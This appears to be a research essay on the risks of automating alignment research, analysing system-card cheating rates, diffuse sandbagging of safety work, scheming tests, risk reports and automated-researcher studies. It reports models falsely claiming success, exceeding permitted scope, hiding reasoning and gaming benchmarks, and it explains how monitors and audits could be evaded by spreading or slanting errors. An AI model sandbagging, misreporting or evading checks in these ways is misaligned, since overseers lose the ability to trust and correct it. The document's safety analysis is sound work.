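Developers now publish some rates of bad behaviour in *system cards*, the reports on safety testing that accompany new models. In a common test, testers give a model a programming task that nobody can complete honestly and count how often it cheats or claims success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two such rates, 45% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as signs that misbehaviour gets worse on harder tasks.

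The 45% is the rate at which Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests when nobody had told it not to. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's results for five models, with and without an instruction against cheating.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
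| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every number is a multiple of 2.5%, which is what 40 attempts per condition would produce. If the samples were that small, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss as chance. The model was evidently able to refrain from cheating, and mostly did when asked not to cheat.

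OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. It showed no deception in any of Apollo's other tests for covert action, meaning hiding or misrepresenting something users would consider important.

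Rates in ordinary work are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. The examples included made-up research results. At that rate, a company that runs a million tasks would get about 2,500 such cases.

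Newer figures vary with the model and the test. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model went beyond its user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's models have improved on a related measure, how often a coding agent gives a dishonest summary of its work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a fall from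 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5.

These rates are weak evidence that training hides errors, because the testers know the task is impossible and so can tell that every claim of success is false. The cards don't establish that human approval caused the behaviour either, since developers also train coding agents on automated tests, which a model can learn to cheat without fooling anyone. The rates do show that capable models still sometimes present failed work as finished, so the quality of checking matters.

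### Would better labels fix it?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still not worry much, because many of these errors are easy to find once somebody looks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concedes this about current models. If hurried judges reward bad work, developers can pay to give judges more time. Wen and colleagues' control experiment also supports the sceptic's view, since training on the right answers worked. So does the record on sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy part of its release tests, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

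The objection is right about many errors. If a developer can get better judgements at a tolerable price, it should be able to correct the fault, and in a low-stakes setting this is worth doing even if it takes a few rounds. But it is hard to know where to spend the money. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before April 2025 and had thought about it, but it saw no reason to hurry in the metrics it was tracking.

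It is also less obvious than it sounds how to get better labels from people. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists several candidate methods as open research questions, among them giving judges more time, letting them discuss their verdicts and pooling the views of several people. More time per verdict means fewer verdicts, so it could hurt as well as help. Another suggestion is to give more weight to judges who feel confident. Wen and colleagues' results are a warning here. After training, their readers were fully confident in more of the wrong answers, so weighting by confidence might have rewarded the most misleading arguments. (Their payment scheme discouraged judges from admitting uncertainty, so the confidence figures are only a rough guide.)

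Better labels also need somebody who can provide them. In the reading task, several people without a time limit had established the correct answers, and in the programming task, each problem came with an average of 34 tests. Any experiment that counts the errors judges miss needs an answer key like these, so it can only count errors that somebody could find. The direct evidence therefore covers faults that hurried or poorly equipped judges miss. None of these studies shows that training on approval produces faults that careful experts with plenty of time also miss. That is a reasonable extrapolation, because the same pressure should act on any judge with a blind spot, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

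A few results bear on this question indirectly. Wen and colleagues tried to catch the misleading programs in their study with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than guessing on a model that had learned to mislead as an unintended result of training. *Why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresent finished work without any sign of a plan to deceive in their written reasoning. Typically, the model just writes that it will now summarise what it has done, so an expert who read the reasoning in full would learn little from it.

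The clearest example comes from the GPT-5.5 system card, though nothing links it to training on human approval. OpenAI was testing whether an AI monitor could tell from the model's written reasoning what had influenced its answers to health questions. In some questions, the patient suggested a diagnosis. The model discussed the suggestion warily, often wondered whether it was a trap, and did not visibly cite it as evidence. The monitor concluded that the suggestion had not influenced the answer, and OpenAI staff who read the same cases found that conclusion reasonable. But across many cases, the model was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. Finding this influence took statistics over many answers, because nobody could have found it by reading a single transcript more carefully. Somebody also had to suspect the influence before they could design the test.

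## Can sabotage of safety research be spread too thin to correct?

The influence that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's health answers was visible only in statistics over many cases, and it may have had no purpose. A system that was trying to mislead people could work in the same way, through many small choices that each look reasonable. The leading example of where this could happen is AI safety research. *Research sabotage* means deliberately making safety research slower or wrong, for example by producing false results or by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

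Research often goes wrong for innocent reasons, such as bugs, promising ideas that lead nowhere and experiments that overrun, so one more failure by an AI agent gives its supervisor little reason for suspicion. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that each bad action could be quite simple. To contribute to a catastrophe, though, the model would have to act this way very often, without failing dramatically more often or more badly than it does on other work. Research sabotage of this kind is a diffuse failure, because the harm comes from the sum of the actions.

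Safety research also produces the tools that developers use to judge later systems. Suppose an AI agent helps to build a test for dishonesty, and the test is slightly too lenient. The developer then uses it to judge the next model, and perhaps to decide part of that model's reward. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems can't corrupt the training process before retraining changes their behaviour. Few other jobs affect that process so directly. A lenient test raises the error rate of every system it helps to train, and those systems may do the next round of research.

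Developers still have a strong reason to use AI for safety research. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early human-level systems could plausibly be low-stakes under sufficiently careful conditions. Such systems could then do the alignment research needed before anyone runs a system that could cause a disaster with a single mistake.

### Counting bad actions

Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on four claims. The first three are that training by debate has worked, that an agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers, and that online training keeps its answers mostly correct during deployment. Together, these establish an error rate. The fourth claim is that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

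Buhl and colleagues imagine an agent working in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a research question, and the agent can use the machines however it likes for a fixed period, say 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The agent can affect the world only through what it sends out or by escaping, so Buhl and colleagues consider false research, malicious code in the output, and escape, but they work through only false research.

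Let Z be the smallest number of individually bad actions that would make the sabotage succeed, n the number of actions in one run, and ε the error rate. The developer has to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent won't take that many in one run. Because Buhl and colleagues treat every error as the worst possible, an accidental error counts towards Z just as a deliberate one does.

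They give no numbers, so suppose a run has 2,000 actions and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. If errors were independent, the chances would be as follows.

| Error rate (ε) | Expected errors in a run | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1.5% | 30 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 2.5% | 50 | about 1 in 2 |
| 3% | 60 | about 92% |

If ε is 1%, the agent has far fewer errors than it needs to succeed, but if ε is 3%, it will probably have enough. A developer who measured ε as 1% when it was actually 3% would therefore probably have no protection, which is worrying because ε is hard to measure.

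The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a system that chooses where to fail can spread its errors unevenly. Over ten runs, a 1% error rate allows 200 errors in 20,000 actions. The system could make 50 of them in the one run that mattered and 150 across the other nine, and still have an overall error rate of 1%. The developer needs a limit that holds in every run, including runs on the questions a saboteur would care about most.

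Buhl and colleagues list what counts as one "action" inside the data centre as an open question. If an action is a single command, n is large and each action can do little. If it is a whole experiment, n is small, but a few bad experiments might be enough to sabotage the research. All three numbers have to use the same unit, and the oversight signal must be able to judge work in that unit.

### What could break the calculation

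Buhl and colleagues also list *defeaters*, possible facts that would undermine their argument. One is that online training may make the agent more capable while it is in use. A more capable agent might need fewer bad actions, which would lower Z. If Z fell from 50 to 20 in the example, a 1% error rate would give the agent about an even chance of success. A developer would have to keep measuring the agent's abilities and revising Z, and measuring those abilities may be getting harder. Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in ability for an unreleased system called Model 2, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

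A more serious problem is that a paper can report only true results but frame them so that readers draw the wrong conclusion. If the oversight signal measures whether the claims are true, the paper adds nothing to the error count, and the calculation leaves out the harm it does. Buhl and colleagues recommend judging the agent's individual actions as well as its finished paper, which they think helps somewhat. They concede that developers may need other methods for errors that are harmful only in combination.

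The calculation also assumes that runs can't build on each other. In the example, ten runs at a 1% error rate would produce about 200 errors, four times the 50 needed for sabotage. The total would probably pass 50 during the third run, within 36 hours at 12 hours a run. But the errors would be hard to combine into one false conclusion unless the ten papers were on related questions, such as whether the same test for dishonesty works.

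Resetting the data centre between runs is supposed to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they all use the same model. Two copies of a model that face the same situation will often make the same choice. A reset can erase the agent's notes, but not a tendency that training has put into the weights. The developers also remember the earlier papers, and their beliefs may shift a little further with each one.

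Despite these problems, the calculation is useful for blatant errors in isolated runs, because it gives developers something definite to measure and a reason to keep each run short. But it protects least against slanted work that contains no identifiable mistake.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic assesses the same danger without calculating Z. Its risk reports list several "pathways" by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the first is diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant research and development. For each pathway, Anthropic lists its reasons for reassurance and rates how much each reason contributes to that reassurance. The table compares the October 2025 pilot report with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, and *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April.

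| Report and model | Model unlikely to try | Institutional checks | Monitoring | Delay Anthropic thought sandbagging unlikely to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Strong | Moderate | Weak | 3 times as long |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Strong | Weak | Weak | 4 times as long |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | 4 times as long |

Monitoring was never rated above "weak". Anthropic thought a model that sandbagged regularly was fairly likely to mention it in its written reasoning often enough for people or automated monitors to notice. But a model may not need to reason about an obvious opportunity to sandbag, and then monitors would have nothing to find. In April, Anthropic added that Mythos Preview seemed better than earlier models at keeping its reasoning covert.

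Most of the reassurance therefore came from Anthropic's judgement that the models weren't inclined to sabotage research, which it based on audits, internal use and experience with similar models. Anthropic also argued in April that rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but wouldn't matter much, while researchers who pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work would notice frequent, severe sandbagging. Its monitoring did find Mythos Preview being dishonest about how it got around obstacles, or trying to make this harder to notice, but in fewer than one completion in 500,000. These cases seemed to come from eagerness to finish a task, and the figure includes only those that monitoring caught.

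There is some evidence that models are more willing to sabotage work in artificial settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, and others in which they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling transcripts is uncomfortably close to corrupting research data. But researchers constructed these high-stakes scenarios, so we can't infer from them how often a model would do anything similar in ordinary work.

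The rating for institutional checks fell and then recovered, but Anthropic had also changed what it was rating. In October and February, it argued that people frequently took part in every critical stage of research. By April, it argued instead that nobody trusted Claude's work on critical tasks without reviewing it, validating important results and looking for bugs. Reviewing work afterwards protects research only if the reviewer can recognise what is wrong. Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable, because people check reliable colleagues less.

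The April estimate of the worst likely delay covered only projects that were the main priority of at least one employee. For these, Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely to produce a fundamentally wrong conclusion about the whole project. A fourfold delay would still be serious, because an experiment that should take a month would take four while research on making models more capable continued at full speed. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that its progress on reducing risk must accelerate to keep up with more capable models.

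In August 2026, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company mainly argued that its models were unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. It argued that a model would have to try repeatedly to cause most kinds of reversible harm, that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt, and that the company could then respond. It treated diffuse sandbagging separately from that argument, on the grounds that sandbagging alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that people might still catch it.

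### What if training never scores the safety work?

Anthropic gave one more weak reason for reassurance in February and April. It trains its models by reinforcement learning (RL) on a wide variety of coding and machine-learning tasks, which penalises poor performance on them. The company expected the effect to carry over somewhat to safety experiments, which involve much of the same work, but it noted that "we don't currently optimize directly for performance on safety-specific tasks in RL."

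The case for low-stakes alignment depends on training the system on the decisions it actually makes. If an agent does a safety experiment badly and no reward depends on that experiment, training doesn't correct the mistake, however quickly the developer retrains. A low error rate on other programming doesn't guarantee a low error rate on safety research, which is the rate that matters here. The two rates would differ most for a model that worked honestly on everything except safety research, which is the behaviour the pathway describes.

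Anthropic had some evidence that its training did carry over. Scores on its safety-related tests improved from one model to the next much as scores on its general tests did. This is evidence against a large, consistent difference in effort, but a small difference would be harder to see. In February, Anthropic said it wasn't confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for unusually poor performance in particular areas of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and in the infrastructure they use.

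Developers could start training models directly on safety tasks, which seems worthwhile for experiments with checkable results. For open-ended research, somebody would have to judge which hypotheses were promising and whether a conclusion followed from the data. If the judges were easy to mislead, training could make the research more persuasive without making it better, as it did with the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task. So omitting this training is not obviously negligent, but it means Anthropic's assessment had a different basis from the debate safety case, in which Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is as hostile as its training allows and rely on retraining to limit its errors. Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that the model wasn't hostile.

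### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments three times. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4 was low and that diffuse sandbagging contributed little to it. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that wouldn't appear in its written thoughts. METR considered this unlikely, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's inclinations and the reliability of monitoring.

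The disagreement matters more for diffuse sandbagging than for most other pathways. A model that wanted to escape from Anthropic's servers would need a complicated plan, which it would probably have to write out, but it could do a mediocre job without any plan. METR also doubted Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable. By doing so, a model might mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

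In its next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against dramatic misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against research sabotage, which could succeed for months without causing anything people would call an incident.

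In a later review, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but again affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI.

Anthropic's own case also relies on the limits of its models' abilities, which protect against some kinds of sabotage better than others. The pilot report classed diffuse sandbagging as needing many bad actions but little skill for each one. A model that couldn't reverse the result of a major experiment unnoticed might still be able to do slightly worse work than it is capable of, though it would struggle to keep this up across thousands of tasks without ever giving itself away. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could underperform on research unnoticed, the model generally either did the work adequately or sabotaged it obviously enough to get caught often. The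 company put little weight on this result because such tests may not bring out a model's full ability. Models have also improved a great deal since Opus 4.

### Would catching a few attempts expose the rest?

A saboteur who has to act many times has many chances to get caught. Anthropic argued in its pilot report that a handful of unambiguous detections could be enough for it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. Suppose sabotage takes 50 attempts and a monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each one. If the attempts are independent, the monitor has about a 92% chance of catching at least one. Once investigators know what to look for, they can search the records for similar cases.

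This argument is strong when a single example proves bad intent. In its April update, Anthropic applied it to *targeted* undermining, a few well-chosen actions that would look clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them. But one bug in an experiment doesn't prove bad intent, so an investigator who finds it fixes it and has no reason to distrust the model's other work.

Diffuse sabotage might still be detectable from overall mistake rates. Suppose a saboteur makes mistakes in 2% of its actions in ordinary work, as an honest agent would, but in 3% of its actions in safety research. An auditor would have to check about 3,800 actions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large AI company could check that many. It would then have to rule out that safety research was simply harder than ordinary work, a comparison Anthropic wasn't confident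 it could make. The audit would also miss any mistakes the auditors didn't recognise.

Counting mistakes won't expose a saboteur who makes no more of them than an honest agent but chooses their direction. Suppose there are 20 small errors, each of which makes a safety method look one point better or worse. If their directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical net error is about four and a half points, but if they all favour the method, the net error is 20 points. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to work out which conclusion each error favoured and already suspect what the saboteur wanted.

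### Doesn't science already cope with mistakes?

Scientists expect some results to be wrong and have learned to work around them. Anthropic said in its pilot report that it tried not to depend too heavily on any one experiment or line of research, and that it tested findings in more ways as it relied on them more. A careless or dishonest researcher usually can't mislead a whole field for long, because other researchers get different results.

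These habits work best when the studies fail independently. Suppose each of five studies has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, and the developer accepts the majority's answer. If the studies are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If one model carries out all five and slants either all of them or none, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The four extra studies then make the conclusion no more reliable, though they probably make the developer more confident in it.

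Anthropic argued in April that a model would find it difficult to spread sabotage thinly because it would have to coordinate across many separate conversations. Copies of Mythos Preview could communicate mainly through text that people or automated monitors might read, so a complicated plan would probably be discovered before it spread to hundreds of copies. This argument is reasonable for complicated plans, but the copies wouldn't need to communicate if training had given them all the same reluctance to help with a certain kind of research.

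Replication by people, or by a model with a different origin, would restore some of the independence but use up much of the time the AI agent was supposed to save. A developer can do this for a few important results, such as the one it uses to decide whether to release a new model. But it would not replicate most of the many smaller findings behind that result, about which tests to trust and which ideas to abandon.

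## Can honest mistakes mislead safety research in the same way?

Many of those smaller findings could be wrong without any sabotage. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that honest mistakes could be enough to convince a developer that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to undermine it.

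AI companies take seriously the plan to have AI do alignment research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Each generation of agents would help study the next, and people would hand over more of the work each time.

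Every round of research ends in what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the system, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where researchers fail to align the next system but believe that they have succeeded, rather than the case where they find no way to align it and at least know that they have failed.

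### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. Tasks without such criteria are *fuzzy*, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, for example when working out what a research paper implies.

Human judgement is an unreliable training signal for *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which are tasks that are hard to define and that people also misjudge systematically. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Recognising buses is fuzzy too, since it is hard to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but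 people do it very well, so their verdicts make a good training signal.

Alignment research involves many such tasks because nobody can safely measure whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance. A developer would have to give it that chance to find out. Researchers use proxies instead. They test honesty in artificial scenarios, examine a model's internal activity, or give a small model a known flaw and see whether their methods detect it. Running one of these tests can be crisp, but deciding what the result implies about a stronger system in real use is fuzzy. Researchers who try to make models more capable have this problem less often because they can usually measure the ability they want on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

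Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement calls. An agent that searches a model for weaknesses has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. Anyone who trusts the agent's report that it found no serious problems is relying on all those choices.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

People also make mistakes in alignment research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find.

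One difference between AI and human researchers is the optimisation pressure described earlier, which leaves the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but reviews don't directly change their brains the way training changes a model.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save its test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, where the model under test could read the name and infer that it was being tested. This would be easy to fix, but reviewers might not think to look for it. A test's wording might also reveal its purpose more subtly, since language models can recognise who wrote a text from small clues.

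The agents' work will probably be more correlated than people's. Even agents that aren't copies of one model may inherit the same biases from a shared reward model, so an agent that checks another's paper may miss the same mistakes.

The volume of research is another problem. According to the position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Reviewers would then have to check a great deal of it quickly. A safety assessment that draws on hundreds of papers also leaves more room for hidden connections between them.

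Finally, people may be unable to follow an argument about a superhuman system at all, perhaps because it relies on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns the agent has learned from vast amounts of data. In that case, extra time and care wouldn't help a reviewer find the mistake in it.

These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much they matter. Reviewers could also protect themselves by trusting AI-written research less. They would believe fewer wrong results, but they would learn less from the right ones, and automation would save much less time. They would still have to guess how much to lower their trust.

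### Ten tests with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if no single study behind it is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. If that theory is false, the evidence in all ten may be invalid.

Suppose a developer at first thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. The developer gives the model ten tests. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. The new model passes all ten.

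If the tests are independent, a scheming model would manage this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The starting odds were even, so Bayes' rule gives

P(scheming | ten passes) = (1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten tests assume the model can't tell that it is in a test. There is a 20% chance that this is false, and then a scheming model behaves well and passes everything. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is now 0.2 + 0.8/1024, or about 0.201, and

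P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.201 / 1.201 ≈ 17%

A developer who overlooks the shared assumption underestimates the risk by a factor of about 170.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with a 20% doubt about the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After the first five tests, more of the same kind are nearly useless, because they can't bring the risk below one in six, or about 17%. One extra test that didn't rely on the assumption, and that a scheming model would pass half the time, would reduce the risk to about 9%. Research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 5% would instead reduce the risk to about 5%. The ten passes should raise the developer's doubt about the assumption from 20% to 33%, because a perfect record is more likely if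 no model can fail the tests.

Real assessments are harder because the developer has no list of shared assumptions with a probability for each. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had treated this as impossible would become unreliable at once. The developer could ask an agent to choose a few key papers and ignore the rest. That would leave fewer connections to account for, but the developer would have to trust the agent's choice. It's also unclear whether debate can combine this kind of evidence.

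### Why retraining does not repair the mistake

Bowkis and colleagues think later experiments correct mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology. Online training relies on similar correction.

A mistaken safety assessment would show up in the next system's behaviour after its release. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks like safety assessment "unsafe to verify". There is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works but may kill the patient, whereas testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

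A company that trains an AI system to make money can raise the stakes gradually. It can start the system on a virtual trading account, move it to a real one, and perhaps later let it run a business. The company can lose money several times and still learn from each loss. The equivalent experiment for a superhuman system would be to deploy it, see whether it caused a catastrophe, and then update its weights.

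So research made up entirely of low-stakes decisions may still lead to a release decision that isn't low-stakes. Before that decision, retraining the research agents can't correct a mistake that their reviewers have accepted. Bowkis and colleagues still think online training is useful. It can reduce distribution shift, but they worry more about the quality of the training signal.

Their argument is strongest when the next system is much more capable or has a lot of power. If a developer releases a slightly better model into a confined setting, the release may be low-stakes, and any failures would supply the missing feedback. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. However, a scheming model would have a reason to behave well until it had a better opportunity, so a release without failures is better evidence against carelessness than against scheming. Griffin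 therefore treats whether progress from one model to the next is continuous as one of the main points in dispute.

### Automated researchers that reduce known failures

The best evidence for optimism comes from two experiments in which AI agents did useful alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and invented facts. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, got a score and tried again.

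For each failure, Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five benchmarks. On each one, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Before each run, an AI monitor read the code, and the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change once the results came in.

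The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour in another. But when the agents had only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

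Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not change how well they did. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

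Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for lost capability. This may reflect the difficulty of getting a training method right first time more than the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find.

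In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

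These results should make us doubt that automated alignment research has to wait for better oversight. They don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about tasks with no reliable score. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because research on them can be scored reliably, which makes it safer to automate.

Even here, a problem got past one of the automatic checks. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with the sample sizes used, this check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues disclose this in an appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough that it could have been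 chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The runs weren't fully independent, since they used the same test questions and only five different models. The later version has a more modest title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

### How agents gamed the score

The earlier experiment concerned a problem closer to the hard part of alignment, namely how a weaker judge can train a stronger system. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), the judge was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was one with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot answers was better, using only the small model's often mistaken labels. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

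PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student would reach 80% with correct labels, and it actually reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, and the other failed on programming. When they applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they implemented the method poorly, but add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they started with.

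The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On the programming data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more reliable, or they ran the programs. Some agents extracted the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so a standard check for overfitting would not have revealed them.

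In the later experiment, monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a winning method. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitors caught. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of agents that train language models, reports that the agents showed they knew the rules against training on test data, yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max gamed one benchmark with three of the four models it was given to train.

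This is hard to classify as either sabotage or honest error, because the agents were pursuing the score they had been given, but some of them knew they were breaking the rules. The result for the developer is much the same, because the safety assessment includes a high score that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

### What a benchmark can decide

A benchmark can show whether one training method reduces measured deception more than another, but it can't establish whether that is the kind of deception that matters, or how much a result on today's models implies about a far more capable successor. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging" to measure while noting that researchers can quantify many common failures.

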